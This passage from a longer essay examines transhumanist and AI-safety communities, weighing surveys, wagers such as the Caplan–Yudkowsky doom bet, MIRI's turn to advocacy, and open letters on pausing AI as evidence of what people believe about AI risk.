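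Many people who are not transhumanists also expect the world to change completely by mid-century, though they expect a different cause. Hughes cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 41% of Americans said they expected Jesus to return by 2050. The IEET's 2013 figures imply that roughly the same share of its readers expected a "cataclysmic" technological upheaval by 2050. The match is a coincidence, but it makes transhumanists' expectations look less eccentric.

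### Optimists and catastrophists as one family

A newer group of critics focuses more on money and influence than on religion. They argue that people who promise a wonderful future with AI and people who warn of extinction belong to one movement, and that outsiders mistake a disagreement within it for a debate between opposing sides.

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. She argues that the extropians' unrestrained optimism had become a liability by the late 1990s, so later transhumanists presented the same goals as a humanitarian project. Some promised that new technology would save lives, while others stressed the danger of extinction but still advocated the technologies that were supposed to cause it. They protected the project from criticism by admitting the dangers first, a tactic she calls "inoculation". As evidence,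 she cites a 2002 document in which Hughes advised transhumanists to show that they cared about safety and equality if they wanted public support.

She puts particular weight on *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by Bostrom. He reasoned that if people settle space, the future could contain an enormous number of lives, and that even one second's delay might cost more than 10²⁹ of them. That seems to call for haste, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose that the universe stays habitable for *T* years and that every year of a settled universe is equally valuable. A delay of *d* years loses a fraction *d*/*T* of the total, while reducing the chance of extinction by *r* saves a fraction of about *r*. The two are equal when

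*d* = *r* × *T*

If *T* is a billion years, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Anyone who accepts the premises should therefore care far more about safety than about speed.

The calculation supports part of Gleiberman's case. In Bostrom's thinking, hope for a vast posthuman future and fear of extinction follow from the same premises, since extinction is so terrible because the future could be so good. But a person who sincerely believed those premises would have talked about danger anyway, without a public relations strategy. The order of events also supports this explanation, since Vinge discussed extinction in 1993 and the WTA's founding declaration mentioned it in 1998, years before Hughes gave his advice. Hughes himself attributes much of the change to an April 2000 essay in *Wired*, in which the computer scientist Bill Joy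 proposed abandoning research on the most dangerous technologies and so forced transhumanists to answer him.

The best-known version of this critique is *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a modern philosophy of spreading minds through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority). Gebru and Torres trace these ideas back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they drive the race to build AGI. They say that people who are enthusiastic about AGI and people who are alarmed by it both see it as a possible route to utopia, and that both groups distract attention from harms AI companies already cause, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They argue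 that nobody can test a machine that is supposed to do everything, so they want engineers to build testable systems with a defined purpose.

Defenders of the movements have objected to both the history and the grouping. Hughes had answered the charge about eugenics in advance. He accepted that eugenics was the most influential attempt of its time to improve humanity biologically, but wrote that nearly all present transhumanists insist on reproductive freedom. He named the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who rejected the eugenicists' authoritarianism, as their closest forerunner. In 2023, when Torres was already using the acronym, Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared the critique to a conspiracy theory in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* and complained that it ignored a long left-wing tradition of hope in technology. Ozy Brennan objected in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024)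 that the label lumps together people who disagree about a great deal.

The critics have good evidence that these movements share founders, donors and ideas, but much less evidence that the members share expectations. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, the median estimate of the loss from misaligned AI was 70% at MIRI, while several people at Bostrom's institute said about 10%. Even if both sides would enjoy the same utopia, effective accelerationists want to build AI as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky wants to stop building it.

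Much of the argument is about values. Two people can agree that a galaxy full of digital minds would be wonderful but disagree about whether AI will kill everyone first. Gebru and Torres object to what such people want, so a survey of what those people expect could neither support nor refute the objection.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as a community that produces its own knowledge through web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research and prize competitions. Each activity recruits people and supplies the others with material. If they are right, a newcomer might see the same estimate on a forum, in a forecast and in a research paper and mistake it for three independent findings.

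This warning is fair for polls of LessWrong users or safety researchers, who read one another's work. It applies less to the AI Impacts surveys. Their organisers have ties to the rationalist community and chose the questions, but most of the thousands of researchers who answered did not work on AI safety. The respondents' median estimate in December 2024 was still a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

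## Bets, money and campaigns as evidence of belief

People's actions may show what they expect better than their survey answers do. Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong, while someone who bets on a date, gives up a job or turns a research institute into a campaign risks money or reputation. But people's actions also depend on what they want, what they can afford and how they will look to others.

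### A wager on the Turing test

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the wager. If Kapor wins, $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group he co-founded. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to his own foundation.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out rules much tougher than a five-minute chat. A committee picks three judges and three people to compete against the computer, and each judge interviews each of the four contestants by text for two hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the people. Kurzweil expected people to merge with computers, and the rules bar anyone whose intelligence machines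 have enhanced from taking part.

In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) argued that people learn mainly from having bodies and emotions and never write most of this knowledge down, so even a machine that had read a whole library would still be recognizable as a machine. Kurzweil answered that a machine would need fully human intelligence to pass a well-designed test, whatever tricks it used, and that a machine with such intelligence would soon far exceed it.

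Language models have since learned from text in much the way Kapor thought would fail. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. Participants picked GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time. If each of the wager's judges were equally easy to fool, the chance of fooling at least two of the three would be

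3 × 0.73² × 0.27 + 0.73³ ≈ 82%

But those judges will have at least 24 times as long. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) ran a stricter version of the test, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. They suspect that short time limits explain earlier successes. GPT-4 is an old model, though, so their result is weak evidence of how a current one would do. In Rao's *AI has passed the Turing test* (2026), Jones calls the test a "game about lying", and the wager's rules allow every contestant to invent a life story.

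The wager is still open. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). When the makers of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman claimed in 2014 that it had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil rejected the claim and predicted a long series of dubious ones, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). This suggests he meant what he wrote about the test's difficulty.

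The wager itself is weaker evidence of what they believed. If the two men put up equal shares, each presumably thought he had a better than even chance, but Kurzweil could have been 51% or 99% sure. The money goes to charity, so neither man gets richer by winning. They also bet only on when a machine would pass, not on whether that would be good for people.

### Betting on the end of the world

A pessimist can only lose money on an ordinary bet on human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay if the pessimist won. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having the optimist, Caplan, pay in advance. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI" ends the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, or if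 somebody deliberately ends the world using an AI under their control.

Let *q* be the probability that Yudkowsky wins and *r* the yearly interest rate after inflation. Over the bet's 13 years, the two sides break even when

100 × (1 + *r*)¹³ = 200 × (1 − *q*)

| Interest rate after inflation | Break-even probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

A pessimist who cares only about money should accept if he thinks the chance of doom is higher than the figure in the right-hand column, and an optimist should accept if he thinks it is lower. At 5.5% interest, Caplan could have doubled his money without betting, so the terms would be no evidence about AI. He described the wager as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner objected in the comments that the bet was just a loan, apart from the publicity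 of two well-known people putting their predictions on record.

The table does not give Yudkowsky's own estimate either. He had lost two bets in 2016, on a match between a Go champion and a computer and on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky explained that by betting against Caplan he was jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to save the world, and that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

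A reader described an older bet that is better evidence of beliefs about the outcome. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody built a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survived. Ignoring interest, the two sides break even if the reader has a 1% chance of winning. The bet has no deadline, so it doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. But Yudkowsky keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds one, so a person who thought superintelligence impossible could have taken his side.

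Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced a second taker, Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. Doubling money in four years is a return of about 19% a year. At 2% interest, Colburn breaks even only if the chance of doom is about 46%, so accepting these terms is stronger evidence of pessimism than accepting Yudkowsky's. However, Colburn, who has also taken a €10,000 bet of this kind, said that besides the money, it mattered to him to show how serious he was.

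Caplan added that he had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. In 2012, Hughes wondered why so few people who expected an AI apocalypse did more than give a couple of dollars to friendly AI research. He had direct action in mind as well as donations, but a person can fear AI and still think sabotage is wrong and useless.

Caplan's argument works only against people who are confident that extinction is close. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years believes the risk is about 1% a year. For a borrower, that is roughly like lowering the interest rate by one percentage point, which is too little to justify a huge loan. A 50% chance within four years is about 16% a year, which should make most bank loans look cheap. Even then, someone who hopes to prevent extinction may care more about a good reputation than about luxuries.

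Either side can collect on a bet about economic growth. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person would rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. On the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the break-even probability is

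60,000 / (60,000 + 240,000) = 20%

MacAskill's side should want somewhat better odds than this, because $240,000 would matter less to them if the world had suddenly become much richer. Anyone who expects AI to cause explosive growth and then kill everyone before the bet pays out should not take their side.

### How the organisations changed

When Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger, the Singularity Institute's staff stopped trying to build a self-improving AI and began working on how to make one safe. They still expected superintelligence, but no longer believed it would be good by default. In 2012 they sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, and the next year, as MIRI, they concentrated on mathematical research.

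The 2009 contest for the WTA's board is weaker evidence of what anyone expected. By Hughes's account, libertarians and singularitarians pushed out the left. They brought in allies such as Patri Friedman, who promoted floating city-states outside any government's control, and later used money from the investor Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's main backer, to dominate the movement. The winners may remember it differently. Hughes also blames the financial crisis for ending the truce between left and libertarian transhumanists, so the quarrel was partly about economics. Since left-wing members outnumbered libertarians, the new board is a poor guide to members' politics, let alone their views on the Singularity.

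MIRI changed course again in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. Malo Bourgon, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, wrote that safety researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The institute would now put policy and communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, summed up the objective as "Shut it Down".

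In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the staff said they made this change because they found the technical problem harder and thought politicians had become more willing to act. The change is therefore good evidence that they had grown more pessimistic about the outcome, but not that they expected AI sooner. Money seems an unlikely motive, since MIRI's revenue peaked at $25.6 million in 2021, before the change, and fell afterwards, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

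Readers disagreed about whether the announcement was wise. Several praised MIRI for admitting that its research had not worked. Another predicted that it would have little political influence but would discourage people from technical research.

MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, still supported transhumanism. They thought people should use the time gained by a halt to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by uploading minds, and let the enhanced people solve the safety problem. A reader objected that even the kindest person, running at superhuman speed for what felt like millions of years, might destroy everyone else by accident. Another reader thought people should accept that they are mortal animals.

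### Accelerate or stop

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began online in 2022, mostly among anonymous Twitter users. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote as "Beff Jezos". He and his co-founders argued that the laws of physics favour forms of life that capture more and more energy, and that people should help this process along. They contrasted themselves with transhumanists by saying they had no particular loyalty to biological life, though Moravec, who thought of robots as humanity's children, would have had little objection to that view.

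The investor Marc Andreessen made the movement respectable among technology executives with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI at all would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. He also appealed to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. But in an essay that June, he had argued that AI is computer code that people build, own and control, and that it has no desires and so cannot decide to kill anyone. Verdon and Andreessen both want to accelerate AI, but Verdon looks forward to new forms of intelligence spreading through the universe, while Andreessen expects a very useful tool.

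On the other side, Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023. Its members want a treaty to stop companies training the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. A supporter might put the chance of extinction at 5% or 95%, or worry more about jobs and propaganda.

Transhumanists and their former allies have taken different sides on whether to halt AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares spent much of 2025 promoting their call for a halt. Ben Goertzel, who has chaired Humanity+, answered their book that October in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He thinks developers should raise AGI through helpful work with people and keep it out of any single company's control. Kurzweil refused to support a six-month pause in 2023 because he found its terms too vague and expected countries that ignored it to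 pull ahead. He was still predicting a good outcome in 2025. Bostrom's 2026 proposal to move quickly and then pause before full deployment fits neither side.

A donation can be a poor predictor of the donor's later position. Thiel once paid for much of Yudkowsky's work, but in lectures in San Francisco in 2025 he described an Antichrist who would try to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky as an example of the type.

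### What a signature shows

Three open letters have drawn support from many leading figures in AI. The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published the first in May 2023 with more than 350 signatures. The signers, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, published a stronger statement, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 people initially signed it. Hinton signed this one too, but Altman and Amodei did not. They may have been just as worried as before, since the head of an AI company can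 agree that a danger deserves attention much more easily than agree to stop work.

"Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July 2026, with signatures from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. They asked the US government to back work with other countries on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher total the next day, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 by 2 August. Mowshowitz quotes a count by company from the first evening in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*:

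| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The organisers had concentrated on senior staff, so these percentages understate support among the people who lead research. Employees who did not sign did not necessarily disagree, since many may not have heard of the letter in time.

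The signers' comments show how little they had to agree on. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping and expected "a thousand beautiful futures" with superintelligent machines. Soares complained that describing a good outcome only as "not guaranteed" in the opening line concealed a disagreement between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2% to 20% and those who put it above 90%. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague, but thought this was necessary to get so many signatures.

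Signing can also make sense at a very low probability. Imagine an engineer who thinks that preparing for a slowdown would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and that extinction would be 10,000 times as bad as the cost of preparing. If her probability of extinction is *p*, preparing is worthwhile when

*p* × 0.1 × 10,000 > 1

She should sign if *p* is anything above 0.1%. Her signature would look the same whether she thought the chance was 0.2% or 90%.

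None of the three letters commits a signer to a date. "Pacing the Frontier" comes closest, stating that leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", but a signer could agree that the companies believe this without believing it too. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2100 could sign the 2025 letter as readily as someone who expects it next year.

### Profit, status and loyalty

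Competition can make frightened people behave like confident ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do. The numbers here are one company's scores in an invented example with a single rival:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
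| Company races | 4 | 2 |

A company gains a point by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 2, although both would prefer to slow down together and score 3. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier" and repeated its theme in his September essay. Their companies still build more powerful models, but this does not prove that either man is insincere.

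It does not prove they are sincere, either. Executives gain publicity by calling their products dangerously powerful, and a company with a lead may benefit from rules that hold back its rivals. Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI and would lose money from a halt. MIRI's staff have spent careers warning about AI and would lose standing if it proved harmless. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. He may have feared the technology, wanted time to catch up, or both.

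Employees also sign letters out of loyalty. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares at a high price. Few signers of "Pacing the Frontier" risked much with their employers, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Anthropic's high share of signers may mean that it attracts worried people, or that its staff found it easy to follow a chief executive who had signed.

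Actions are the most convincing evidence of belief when people give up a lot and gain little in return. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal shows that he cared a great deal about being free to speak, but it doesn't show when he expected superintelligence, since someone who thought OpenAI reckless and superintelligence fifty years away could have made the same choice.
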